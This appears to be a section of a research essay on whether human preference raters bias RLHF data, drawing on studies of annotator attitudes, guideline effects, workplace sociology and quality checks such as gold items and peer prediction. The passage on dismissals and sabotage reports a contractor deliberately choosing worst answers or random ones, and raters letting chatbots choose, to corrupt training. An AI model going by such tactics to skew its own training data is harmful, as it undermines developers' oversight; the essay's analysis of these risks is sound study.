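The two reward models that the researchers trained on each dataset kept most of the raters' ordering. On Anthropic's data, they went against the consensus about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the raters. A reward model learns regularities in people's choices and tends not to reproduce isolated mistakes, so some of the raters' departures were probably random error. The remaining departures might reflect a leaning the raters share, or mistakes by the reward models or GPT-4o, or some of each.

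The wording of the question made a considerable difference. In the PKU data, the ranking based on helpfulness judgments alone differed from the overall ranking by 25.6%, and the one based on safety judgments alone differed by 32.1%. Both gaps are larger than those between the raters and the reward models trained on their choices. A developer can evidently change which principles rank highest by asking raters a different question, whatever the raters believe.

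The chatbots did not move towards the raters' ordering after RLHF with these reward models. Their scores changed by only a few percentage points, mostly within the margin of error. The Llama-3 chatbot disagreed with Anthropic's consensus more often than random guessing would, so it may simply have been bad at comparing answers when prompted to. GPT-4o's near-perfect score is also uninformative, because GPT-4o supplied the verdicts that made up the consensus.

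All the chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, and the test had them choose between two existing answers. Razeghi argues that fixed pairs can't show how a model behaves when it writes its own answers, for instance how often it asks the user to clarify. A model might have learned to apply the raters' priorities when it writes but not when it compares other models' answers.

### Do raters' attitudes give their choices a direction?

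The third premise requires raters' views to affect their choices in a consistent way. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from research on offensive language. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of people in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. They then answered questions about their politics and seven other attitudes, including their views on free speech, tradition and race.

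Participants' attitudes were strongly associated with how they rated the anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. Racism ratings were also lower among participants who believed that offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47) and among more conservative participants (−0.44), but higher among those who believed that hate speech harms its targets (0.53). These associations overlap because the attitudes were correlated with one another.

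In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post, which is closer to how a company would collect labels. The associations with racist beliefs and with concern about hate speech were in the same direction as in the first study, though they were fairly small. Raters who were more conservative also rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

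Conservative raters were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and harsher on swearing and African American English, so the effect of a conservative workforce would depend on the posts being rated. In a mixed workforce, the raters' differences would partly cancel out. The first study's participants were 59% liberal and 29% conservative, and a vendor that recruited elsewhere might get different proportions. According to Sap and colleagues, some developers of hate speech datasets have selected raters for their liberal views.

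In a pilot analysis, the researchers also examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores the toxicity of text. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

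But these raters weren't following a rule, because Sap and colleagues asked for their own perceptions and deliberately gave them no definition of toxic language. They suggest that the detailed definitions in many other datasets could reduce the differences between raters, though they note that some of those datasets are still biased against African American English. Röttger and colleagues varied the guidelines and found far more agreement under detailed ones, but they did not test whether raters' attitudes mattered less as a result. Neither experiment measured what people with different attitudes do when a rule leaves them a choice, which is the evidence the third premise needs.

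*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. Participants receive different definitions of media bias, some longer than others, and rate the same articles. The researchers also measure participants' political orientation and attitudes to gender, and hypothesised that the choice of definition would affect ratings more than these attitudes would. Even this design doesn't measure whether participants agree with the definition they receive. Their political orientation doesn't show this either, because a conservative and a liberal could both think the same definition is a good one.

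A rater's attitudes can affect how she reads a rule even when she accepts it. Suppose a rater believes racism is no longer a serious problem, and the guidelines tell her to mark down racist answers. She may think the rule is foolish and apply it as rarely as she can. Or she may sincerely support it but see racism in fewer answers than her colleagues do. Her ratings would lean the same way in both cases, but only the first would support the argument that disagreement with the rules causes drift. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases using correlations between attitudes and ratings.

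### A lean that comes from the instructions

Raters can also lean the same way because they have all read the same document. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions that typically included about eight examples. Parmar and colleagues identified the most common short word pattern in each set of instructions, then counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

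On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions. One dataset was meant to test whether a model understands how long events last. All three examples in its instructions used "How long", and so did 87.6% of the questions, although the workers could have asked for "the duration" or "how much time". In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without giving any examples, the main pattern became much less common, which suggests that the examples caused at least part of the repetition.

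These workers were writing questions, which gives people more opportunity to copy than choosing between two answers does, but something similar could happen in preference data. If every example of a good answer in a set of rating guidelines happens to be short and use bullet points, raters may start to prefer such answers, even though no rule mentions length or layout. That preference would move the data away from what the developer meant, and it would be strongest among raters who studied the guidelines carefully, who may well be the ones who agree with the guidelines most.

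### Vague prompts, personal taste and inconsistent judgments

Hate speech divides people along familiar political lines, but most chatbot conversations are about more ordinary things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two preference datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each pair. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent, raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in the first dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the second, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, six of which were:

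| Likely cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
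| Errors | Mistakes that some raters missed or thought minor | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories concerned refusals, such as whether a chatbot should have refused and which of two refusals was better. These were fairly common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2. A pair could have more than one cause, so the figures don't add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity or a vague prompt. They worked this out from the prompts and answers and did not ask the raters, so the table would leave out any reason the researchers didn't think of.

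Raters seem to differ mostly in ordinary tastes. One rater prefers a 53-word answer about whether to buy a gold or a silver necklace, another prefers the 356-word version, and probably neither is defying a guideline. Raters with different tastes can still share an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters as a whole favoured longer answers, even though individuals often disagree about length.

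Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the answers or from the way the task is set up. They had 33 computer science students re-rate 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per item. The deliberately generic instructions asked about "quality" without defining it, which left the students about as much room for judgment as raters could have. Each student scored answers individually on a scale of 1 to 5 in one session and compared them in pairs in another.

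Two students comparing answers directly made the same choice (A, B or neither) 59% of the time. A student's scores matched the same student's direct choices only 60% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Outright reversals were less common, at 12% for a single student in different formats and 19% for two students making direct comparisons. Even so, people without detailed guidelines clearly don't have a settled opinion of every answer.

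The items that divided the students also changed with the format. Only about a quarter of the most disputed items in one format were among the most disputed in the other, and the researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions. They also name the choice of raters as a major source of disagreement, but they based this mostly on comparing the students with language models, and two students per item are too few to show which students had consistent tastes of their own. The study is therefore better evidence about task design than about differences between people.

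### How much of a lean could come from disagreement

Suppose a developer considers a warm and a plain opening equally good, and the rules don't cover the choice. Raters who accept the rules supply 70% of the ratings and choose the warm opening 60% of the time, because most people like a little warmth. Raters who reject the rules as too cold supply the other 30% and choose it 70% of the time. The warm opening then wins 63% of the time (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70%), which is 13 percentage points above an even split. If the dissenters chose as the others did, it would still win 60% of the time, so only three of the 13 points come from disagreement with the rules. The other ten come from a taste both groups share.

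These rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured the real ones. Buyl and colleagues had no record of what raters thought of any guidelines, Sap and colleagues' raters had no rules to reject, and Zhang and colleagues did not know which raters accepted their rules.

Raters who object to the same rule may also want different things. Tom finds the rule about personal experience too strict, but another rater might find it too lenient because it doesn't ban sympathy altogether. A developer should expect raters to lean the same way only if most of them object for similar reasons, which is plausible when most users would also find the rule too strict.

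When ratings lean toward a particular style, raters' disagreement with the rules is therefore a poor first explanation. Shared tastes, the examples in the guidelines or the wording of the task could each produce the lean without any disagreement. Disagreement is a more plausible cause on moral and political subjects, where raters' attitudes are measurably linked to their ratings and a vendor might recruit mostly from one side. Even there, some of the lean could come from raters who accept the rule but interpret it according to their other beliefs.

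## Informal resistance and withheld effort

Tom could read both cover letters to the end and look up the rule, or he could skim the opening lines and click. If he chooses A either way, the record is the same and the developer pays the same amount. A rater can therefore withhold effort even when the guidelines are clear. The second premise allows for this, since it covers unobserved effort as well as cases that the rules leave open.

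In informal resistance, workers quietly withhold effort or depart from the rules without organising. Sociologists have mostly studied it in factories, where they wanted to know how much people produced. Developers instead worry about whether raters who withhold effort also end up favouring one kind of answer.

### Two kinds of restriction in a machine shop

Donald Roy took a job in the machine shop of a steel plant to pay for his studies at the University of Chicago. He ran a drill there for eleven months in 1944 and 1945 and wrote up his notes from memory after each shift. Neither the managers nor his workmates knew he was studying them. His 1952 article on the shop, which appeared in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), is a classic of the sociology of work.

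The company paid by the piece but guaranteed workers at least 85 cents an hour. Roy's hourly piecework earnings fell into two separate clusters. In about half of his hours, he produced less than 85 cents' worth of parts, most often between 35 and 54 cents. In the other half, he mostly turned in between $1.25 and $1.34 worth. He exceeded $1.34 for only an hour and a half in ten months.

The upper clump came from what Roy calls quota restriction, in which operators on well-paid jobs worked up to an agreed maximum and then stopped. When Roy said he would be happy to average $1.25 an hour, Jack Starkey, an experienced driller, told him angrily that $1.25 was the most anyone could turn in, because a higher figure would bring the time-study men down to cut the price. Starkey later explained that $1.29 was acceptable and $1.30 was not. Roy tried 20 of these jobs at full speed and found he could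 have averaged about $2 an hour. By his last two months, he was idle for about two of every eight hours he spent on such work.

The lower clump came from goldbricking. When a job's price put the quota out of reach, operators did very little and took the guaranteed rate. Sometimes they also held back to bargain for a better price. For at least nine months, Starkey and the men who shared his machine on the night shift made only two or three hinge bases an hour while they argued for more, and the company raised the price from 23 cents to 28 and then 31. One of them, Al McCann, had reckoned that nobody could make four an hour, but he made more than five after he gave up on a further rise.

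Roy could not always tell by watching whether a worker had stopped at his quota or was deliberately going slow on a job. He once asked an idling neighbour whether he had already reached his quota, and learned that the man was going slow because the company had yet to price the job. A developer looking at stored preferences has even less evidence of why a rater withheld effort.

The operators in Roy's shop limited how many parts they made, but those parts still had to pass inspection. A rater who withholds effort usually still submits a rating, so the developer gets worse ratings rather than fewer. Slowing down made financial sense there only because the operators had a guaranteed wage. A freelancer paid a fixed sum per label, as some in Sofia were, earns less by slowing down and more by hurrying. Raters paid by the hour are closer to Roy's position, although a time limit on each task restricts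 how much they can slow down.

### Rules nobody enforces and games worth winning

A rule can also fail without anyone resisting it. In the late 1940s, Alvin Gouldner and a research team studied a gypsum mine and its attached factory to see how well Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy fitted them (Talking About Organizations, *Patterns of Bureaucracy*). Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* distinguishes three situations. In a mock bureaucracy, managers do not enforce the rules and workers do not obey them. In a representative bureaucracy, managers enforce the rules and workers obey them. In a punishment-centred bureaucracy, managers try to enforce the rules and workers resist.

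Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, summarises examples of all three from the plant. People observed the no-smoking rule only when the safety inspector visited. Managers and workers had agreed on the safety rules. A new manager named Peel used penalties to enforce a rule against absenteeism, but the miners successfully resisted it.

Rating guidelines could contain mock rules too. If they require raters to check every factual claim, but the time limit makes this impossible and reviewers don't expect it, raters will reward answers that merely sound right. Their ratings will depart from the guidelines in the same direction, even if they all agree that facts should be checked.

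Gouldner traces the miners' success to their solidarity and their feeling that such dangerous work entitled them to resist. Burawoy thinks this leaves out the conditions that made resistance possible. The miners apparently earned group piece rates, which favour a particular way of organising work. In South Africa, mine owners imposed military discipline on black workers doing equally dangerous work, because those workers had few rights inside or outside the mines. By this reasoning, contractors whom a vendor can remove at any moment would find it hard to resist openly, however much they disliked a rule.

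Michael Burawoy worked in Roy's factory some thirty years after Roy and compared their experiences in *Manufacturing Consent*. The operators were still trying to "make out", their term for producing enough to beat the standard rate. Roy had treated their tactics as part of an ongoing conflict with management. Burawoy saw making out as a game and argued that people trying to win a game tend to accept its rules. In Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he said the employer's task was to "organize their consent".

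Daniel is playing a game of this kind when he guesses what his reviewer wants. If the reviewer follows the guidelines closely, trying to win will make Daniel apply them faithfully, whatever he thinks of them. He may complain without affecting the data, like the privately cynical employees who kept performing the company's rituals. But if the reviewer has favourite answers of his own, Daniel will learn those too.

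### How separate acts can point the same way

Workers who hold back independently should mostly add random error, but a shared norm can produce a consistent pattern. Researchers in the Hawthorne studies of around 1930 concluded that informal groups of workers could hold down output, as Franke (1978) recounts. In Roy's shop the norm was precise to the cent, and experienced men taught it to newcomers. The day after Roy first reached the quota, Joe Mucha, who ran the same machine on the day shift, warned him not to go above it. As a result, Roy earned between $1.25 and $1.29 in nearly two-thirds of the hours in which he made out. If each worker had chosen his own stopping point, the shop's output would have been more spread out.

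But this norm concerned the number of parts. A team of raters who agreed to finish no more than 30 tasks a day would give the developer less data but wouldn't bias it. To cause drift, a norm would have to affect which answer raters choose. Raters might tell one another, for example, to choose the shorter answer when in doubt because it is easier to justify. Contractors on OpenAI-related projects ask each other for advice in Slack channels, but in the best-documented use of these channels, they help one another enforce the rules by posting suspicious work and asking whether AI wrote it.

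They also have options that Roy's workmates lacked. His French editors point out that wartime workers could not easily leave their jobs and that unions had promised not to strike. A contractor who dislikes a project can often stop accepting tasks.

People don't always need a norm to act in the same direction, however. The political scientist James C. Scott made this point about peasants in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), based on fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. Richer farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, and their poorer neighbours lost harvest work. The poor responded with foot-dragging, gossip, petty theft and feigned ignorance. Scott argues that such acts need little or no planning, because people in the same position can see for themselves what to do. He also argues that the combined effect of these acts can be large even when each is trivial.

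Raters who dislike the same rule are also in the same position, so they might evade it in the same way without ever speaking to each other. But Scott's villagers were losing their livelihoods to the machines. A contractor who finds the chatbot's tone too cold has much less reason to resist, and she may lose her job for breaking the rule.

Raters can also use the guidelines to coordinate, by working to rule. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes this tactic, in which workers follow the agreed rules so exactly that production slows drastically. It works because the rules usually fit the real work badly, so the job gets done only when people use common sense. It is also hard to punish, since nobody has disobeyed.

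In the earlier example of a short story narrated by a chef, a rater who works to rule marks the story down for claiming personal experience. She knows that the developer didn't mean to ban fiction, but she no longer wants to make up for its poor wording. Other resentful raters will mark down the same stories because they have read the same sentence, so the ratings will drift from what the developer meant while still matching the guidelines. This is probably the most plausible way for withheld effort to turn disagreement into drift. But a nervous rater who agrees with the rule may read it just as literally, so the data alone would not show why raters marked the stories down.

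### Dismissals and a claim of sabotage

The most recent account of contractors withholding effort is Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media on 22 September. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said dismissals happened "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and "felt no joy in the work".

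Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The contractors and Mercor therefore agree that some workers use language models and are dismissed for it, but neither gave a number. "Tons" among thousands might mean 1% or 20%, and it includes only people who were caught.

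A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer in order to sabotage training, and at other times gave the answers "zero attention" and chose at random. They had felt guilty about the work at first. IBTimes Australia quotes them as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", though they were unsure how much difference their ratings made, given the hundreds of other raters.

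This is one anonymous person's account of their own conduct, and an outsider would find it hard to verify. If accurate, it shows that at least one person has done this, but not how many others have. The contractor wanted to damage the models, which is a much broader objection than thinking a rule about emojis or warmth is mistaken.

Their doubt about the effect is well founded. Suppose careful raters would choose A over B 80% of the time. If one of 300 equally busy raters clicks at random on half of her tasks and reverses her real choice on the other half, she will choose A 35% of the time, and the overall rate will fall from 80% to about 79.85%. If one rater in 20 did the same, A would still win nearly 78% of the time. A saboteur could do more damage on a pair that nobody else rates, but she would still need many allies to change what the reward model learns in general.

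### How much crowd work AI does

Figures on AI use by crowdworkers mostly concern writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. That estimate was made soon after ChatGPT's release, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Participants may under-report this use because it could cost them their pay.

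Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported noticing answers written by a language model, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers, so they do not show how many workers used AI or how many answers it affected. Some researchers may also have mistaken fluent human writing for AI text, or missed AI text that read naturally. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

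Of the 127 researchers who described how AI-written answers might affect research, 24 said these answers were more uniform than human ones, 12 worried they would amplify the models' biases, and 16 said they added noise. Uniform or biased answers could move a dataset in one direction, while noise would only weaken it. These are opinions, and no one in the survey measured which effect was larger.

The figures may overstate chatbot use for simple ratings, because choosing between two answers takes only a click and a chatbot saves less effort there than on an essay. But raters on Project Lily also summarise what the user wants and write critiques of the answers. If a rater chooses an answer herself and has a chatbot write up the reasons, the preference is still hers. If the chatbot also chooses the answer, the preference data records its judgment as hers.

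A measured rate of plain inattention would be useful for comparison, but Christiano and colleagues only assumed the 10% rate of random answers in their reward model. The closest measured figure comes from the image-labelling study described earlier, in which fewer than 1% of the crowdworkers became much less accurate during the session. The study's method would miss anyone who was careless from the start.

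### Which behaviour could cause drift

| Behaviour | Likely trace in the ratings | Could it cause drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | An even split, whatever the answers are like | No, but it weakens the signal |
| Choosing the worse answer by the guidelines | The opposite of careful raters' choices | Not if it happens equally on all kinds of pairs; it weakens the signal faster |
| Choosing the answer one personally likes less | The rater's own taste in reverse | Yes, if many saboteurs share a taste |
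| Applying a rule literally | Harmless exceptions lose along with real violations | Yes, from what the developer meant, but not from the written guidelines |
| Skipping a rule that nobody enforces | Violations cost an answer little or nothing | Yes, from the written guidelines |
| Judging by a shortcut, such as length | Choices follow one surface feature | Yes, towards that feature |
| Letting a chatbot choose | Choices follow the chatbot's habits | Yes, if raters use similar chatbots |

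Deliberately bad ratings, like careless ones, mostly weaken the signal. But if a saboteur judges by her own taste and prefers warm letters, she will deliberately choose the cold one, which is what the guidelines call for. Her sabotage would then partly cancel the bias of raters like Tom, who choose warm answers because they like them.

AI-made ratings are more likely to cause drift, because a chatbot tends to favor the same features in every task. Suppose the developer considers answers with and without bullet points equally good, and 90% of the ratings split evenly between them. If the other 10% come from a chatbot that picks the answer with bullet points nine times out of ten, bullet points win 54% of the time (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%). In the earlier example, dissenting raters had to supply 30% of the ratings to push warm openings to 56%. People with a similar opinion still differ from one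 another, so it takes more of them to produce a similar shift.

The rates in this example are invented, but there is some evidence that a chatbot's priorities differ from raters'. In Buyl and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o ranked the principles quite differently from Anthropic's raters. If raters relied on different chatbots, the chatbots' biases might partly cancel out. If most raters used the developer's own chatbot, the developer would be paying for ratings that reinforce its model's existing habits. A chatbot given the guidelines might follow the clear rules better than a tired rater would, in which case its habits would affect only the cases the guidelines leave open.

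A rater can do all of this without disagreeing with a rule. The contractor who needed a boost may have thought the guidelines were sensible.

### Pay and deadlines as a rival explanation

Roy's evidence mostly supports explanations based on pay. The same operators, under the same foremen and shop rules, worked hard on one job and loafed on the next depending on the price. When McCann asked Roy how many parts he would need to make to earn $1.20 an hour and heard that it was 18 or 19, he slowed down at once. Men who regularly reached the quota on good jobs held back as much as anyone on bad ones. Roy found his workmates constantly calculating their own interests, whereas Elton Mayo, who interpreted the Hawthorne findings, had blamed restricted output on workers' failure to understand management's economic reasoning. Still, Roy did not treat the operators' talk of price cuts as proof that fear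 of cuts made them stop at the quota. He thought that only an experiment that reduced the fear could settle the question.

At the gypsum plant, workers lost motivation and eventually went on strike after managers replaced a lenient regime with strict rules and close supervision. They seem to have been angrier about the rules than about the pay. But the company was also installing $1.5 million of new machinery and facing stronger competition. Burawoy suggests that stricter discipline might have come even if the lenient former manager had lived.

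Some of what looks like withheld effort may also be a fair exchange of work for pay. According to Talking About Organizations, Tom Lupton, who worked in two factories in 1955 and 1956 to study their workers, was concerned that earlier researchers had treated managers' goals as beyond question. If a rater's pay covers two minutes per pair of responses and she spends two minutes on each, she is withholding effort only by the standard of a developer that wanted her to spend ten.

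Low pay can't be the whole explanation for bad ratings, since some assignments on OpenAI's projects reportedly pay more than $50 an hour. But the dismissed contractors may not have earned that much, and a high hourly wage doesn't help someone whose deadline is too short. Still, the contractors' own explanations suggest that disagreement with the guidelines wasn't the reason. The one who used AI called the work joyless, and the one who claimed sabotage wanted to harm the models. In the comments that 404 Media published, neither objected to a particular rule.

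A developer could test whether raters depart from the guidelines because of low pay, haste or disagreement. The same raters would apply some rules they accept and others they reject, in random order, with the same pay and time limit. If low pay or haste is the cause, they should depart from both sets of rules about equally often on pairs of similar difficulty. If disagreement is the cause, they should depart more often from the rules they reject, mostly by favouring answers that those rules disfavour. The developer could then give half of the raters more time. If departures disappeared with more time, it would be hard to attribute them to disagreement.

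Haste can also cause drift, because a hurried rater is more likely to use a shortcut, such as choosing the answer that looks more thorough, than to click at random. Suppose the developer has no preference between a long answer and a short one, and 40% of the ratings come from hurried people who choose the long one 65% of the time, while the other raters choose each answer equally often. The long answer then wins 56% of the time, the same share that warm openings won with 30% dissenters. Giving raters more time might reduce this lean, but rewriting the guidelines to win them over would not.

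## What quality checks remove and what they add

The fourth premise is that the vendor's and developer's checks do not remove a shared lean. In the earlier example, raters who thought the rules too cold supplied 30% of the ratings and raised warm openings from 50% to 56%. A check that removed all of these raters would return the rate to 50%, and one that removed half would leave it at about 53.5%. A check that removed only people who click at random would slightly increase the lean, because random clicks dilute it. If such people had supplied a tenth of the ratings, removing them would raise the rate to 56.7%.

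Quality checks also change how the remaining raters behave, since a rater who fails them may lose pay or work. The checks can therefore add bias to the data as well as remove it.

### Gold items need obvious answers

Gold items are good at catching raters who don't read the tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and should look like any other task. If careful raters split evenly over an item, a rater's answer doesn't show whether she thought about it. If the item looks unusual, she can answer it carefully and rush the rest.

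One study looked for gold items, which check raters against an expected answer, by having a reward model predict people's choices and keeping the pairs with the most lopsided predictions. In most of the six preference datasets tested, the most lopsided tenth of predictions matched the recorded human choice more than 90% of the time. An experiment with 90 raters then compared these gold items with explicit attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold item right were also more accurate on ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one. The accuracy gap between raters who passed and those who failed was smaller for the explicit checks.

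This is evidence that gold items test attention. It is weaker evidence that they identify good judgment, because a thoughtful rater with an unusual preference would also have lost accuracy on the ordinary pairs. The paper notes that language tasks usually have no clearly correct label.

Gold items with certain answers also leave out contested pairs, where a lean like Tom's would appear. He follows the rule about personal experience, so he passes every gold item that tests it. A developer could also set gold answers for contested pairs, but raters who failed them would then learn an unwritten rule. This might remove the raters' lean by replacing their taste with the developer's.

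A bonus for passing can also lead a rater who passes comfortably to reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues model the arrangement as a game in which the company sets the mark and the rater then decides how much effort to make. Adding gold items measures her performance more precisely, which also makes it safer for her to aim close to the mark. To get more effort, the company has to adjust the mark or the pay.

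### What an audit measures

A reviewer audit can cover contested pairs, but it then has trouble distinguishing a careless rater from one who disagrees with the reviewer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who considers a share η of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The chance that she agrees with the reviewer is:

agreement = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

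Here p is the probability that a careful rater chooses answer A, and e is the probability that the reviewer does. If both are 0.9, a rater who is always careful agrees with the reviewer 82% of the time. If both are 0.6, she agrees only 52% of the time, barely more than someone who clicks at random. If the reviewer chooses the plain letter 90% of the time but Tom, judging carefully by his own taste, chooses it only 30% of the time, they agree 34% of the time. Tom then looks worse than Priya, who agrees with the reviewer 50% of the time without reading anything.

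Small audits are unreliable even without such disagreements. For three of the four datasets the researchers examined, a company would have to check between 100 and 500 pairs per rater to distinguish careful raters from careless ones reasonably well. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the checker knows exactly how people's preferences divide on every pair. If a rater completes 1,000 pairs a week, her reviewer might have to redo several hundred of them. The company might as well pay the reviewer to do the rating, but it would then need some way to check the reviewer.

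Reviewers can check ratings better when raters explain their choices, as Project Lily's contractors do in their critiques. A reviewer who reads Tom's explanation can see that he read both letters. But raters like Daniel learn what reviewers like, so reviewers who share a taste can spread it through the whole workforce.

### Paying raters to match one another

Vendors can avoid relying on one reviewer by comparing raters with each other. Over enough tasks, an agreement threshold will catch a rater who often disagrees with the others, but it will miss any lean that most raters share. It also gives raters a reason to hide views they think most others don't share.

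Suppose the vendor pays Tom ten cents whenever his choice matches a randomly picked rater's. He prefers the warm opening, but he expects 70% of the others to choose the plain one. He can therefore expect to earn an average of seven cents by choosing plain and three by choosing warm, so he has a financial reason to choose plain whatever he thinks of it. Everyone else who shares his expectation has the same reason. The dataset could then show unanimous support for an answer that 30% of the raters dislike. If raters are wrong about each other's tastes, they could settle on an answer that most of them dislike. Raters have the same incentive if they need a minimum agreement score to keep the job.

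Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, to reward honest answers when nobody knows the correct ones. In a 2005 scheme by Miller and colleagues, the payer turns each rater's choice into a forecast of what another rater will choose. Suppose one rater, Tom, prefers a warm opening to a plain one. His preference is some evidence that the warm opening is good, so another rater is slightly more likely to choose it than if Tom had preferred plain. Say the chance that the other rater chooses warm is 30% if Tom prefers warm and about 23% if he prefers plain. The payer records "warm" as a forecast of 30% and "plain" as a forecast of 23%, then pays for accuracy. Because Tom prefers warm, 30% is the more accurate forecast, so he can expect to earn more by answering "warm" even though he thinks most people will choose plain.

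However, the payer has to know both percentages in advance. And if the payer subtracts the squared error of the forecast from a full bonus of 1, Tom gains less than half a percent of that bonus by telling the truth.

A 2013 scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh scores raters without asking them for forecasts. A rater gains a point if she matches a colleague on the same pair, and loses a point if her choice on a second pair matches the colleague's choice on a third. Someone who always chooses "plain" gains nothing on average, because she matches the colleague equally often in both comparisons. If 80% of raters prefer the warm answer in half of the pairs and 80% prefer the plain answer in the other half, two honest raters match 68% of the time on the same pair (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time on different pairs. Each therefore earns 0.18 points on average.

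But peer prediction rewards any information that raters share, including what they learn from written guidelines. If the guidelines call for warm answers in half of the pairs and plain answers in the other half, raters who all apply them match every time on the same pair and half of the time on different pairs. They average 0.5 points, so Tom would earn more if everyone followed the guidelines than if everyone reported their own tastes. The scheme stops him from giving the same popular answer to every pair, but it doesn't get him to reveal that he disagrees with a rule.

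Peer prediction also works badly for raters with unusual tastes. A rater who reliably prefers the opposite of what most others prefer would lose points by answering honestly. Liu and colleagues see such differences between raters as a general obstacle to using existing quality checks for preference data.

### Removing raters who disagree

A vendor may go further and dismiss raters whose agreement is low. Suppose each rater judges 100 pairs, of which a clear rule settles 60 and the guidelines leave 40 open. Tom agrees with the majority on 57 of the clear pairs and 10 of the open ones, for a total of 67. Priya agrees on 30 of the clear pairs and 20 of the open ones, for a total of 50. If the vendor requires 70, it dismisses both. If it had counted only the clear pairs, Tom would have scored 95% and Priya 50%.

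Dismissing the raters who agree least often with the majority moves the ratings closer to what the developer meant if only a minority leans towards warmth, and in that case the fourth premise fails. If most raters have the lean, the check strengthens it in the data. Suppose 70% of the ratings come from people who choose warm openings 70% of the time, and the rest come from people who choose them half the time. Warm openings then win 64% of the time. The raters who split evenly agree with the majority least often, and once the vendor dismisses them, warm openings win 70% of the time.

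A developer that wants raters to apply its judgment can argue that quality checks should remove dissent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's public specification of model behaviour "a north star for intended behavior" and a shared framework for training and evaluation. Outsiders can read and criticise the specification. If thousands of contractors quietly followed their own tastes instead, the chatbot would behave in ways that nobody had chosen or could look up. A contractor who keeps breaking a clear rule therefore isn't doing the job, even if her objection is sincere.

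This argument is persuasive for clear rules but weaker for open cases, where the developer has made no decision for the rater to apply. A vendor that dismisses Tom for his choices in open cases is enforcing other contractors' tastes. It also loses someone who could have told the developer that a rule gives bad results. The developer could reject a rating that breaks a rule but still ask the rater what was wrong with the rule.

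### Comparing raters with themselves

Liu and colleagues propose a check that does not penalise disagreement with others. The vendor shows a rater some pairs twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. If she treats a share η of the pairs carefully, and δ is the chance that she is unsure enough to guess even when careful, the expected agreement is:

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats her choice 95% of the time, compared with 86% for one who is careful with 80% of the pairs and 50% for one who clicks at random. Tom scores as well as Maria because the formula doesn't include his opinion of the rule. For the same reason, the check can't remove his lean, and even a rater who always chose the longer answer would score 100%.

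Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use inconsistency to ask whether raters have preferences at all. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer someone without an opinion gives because she was asked. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.

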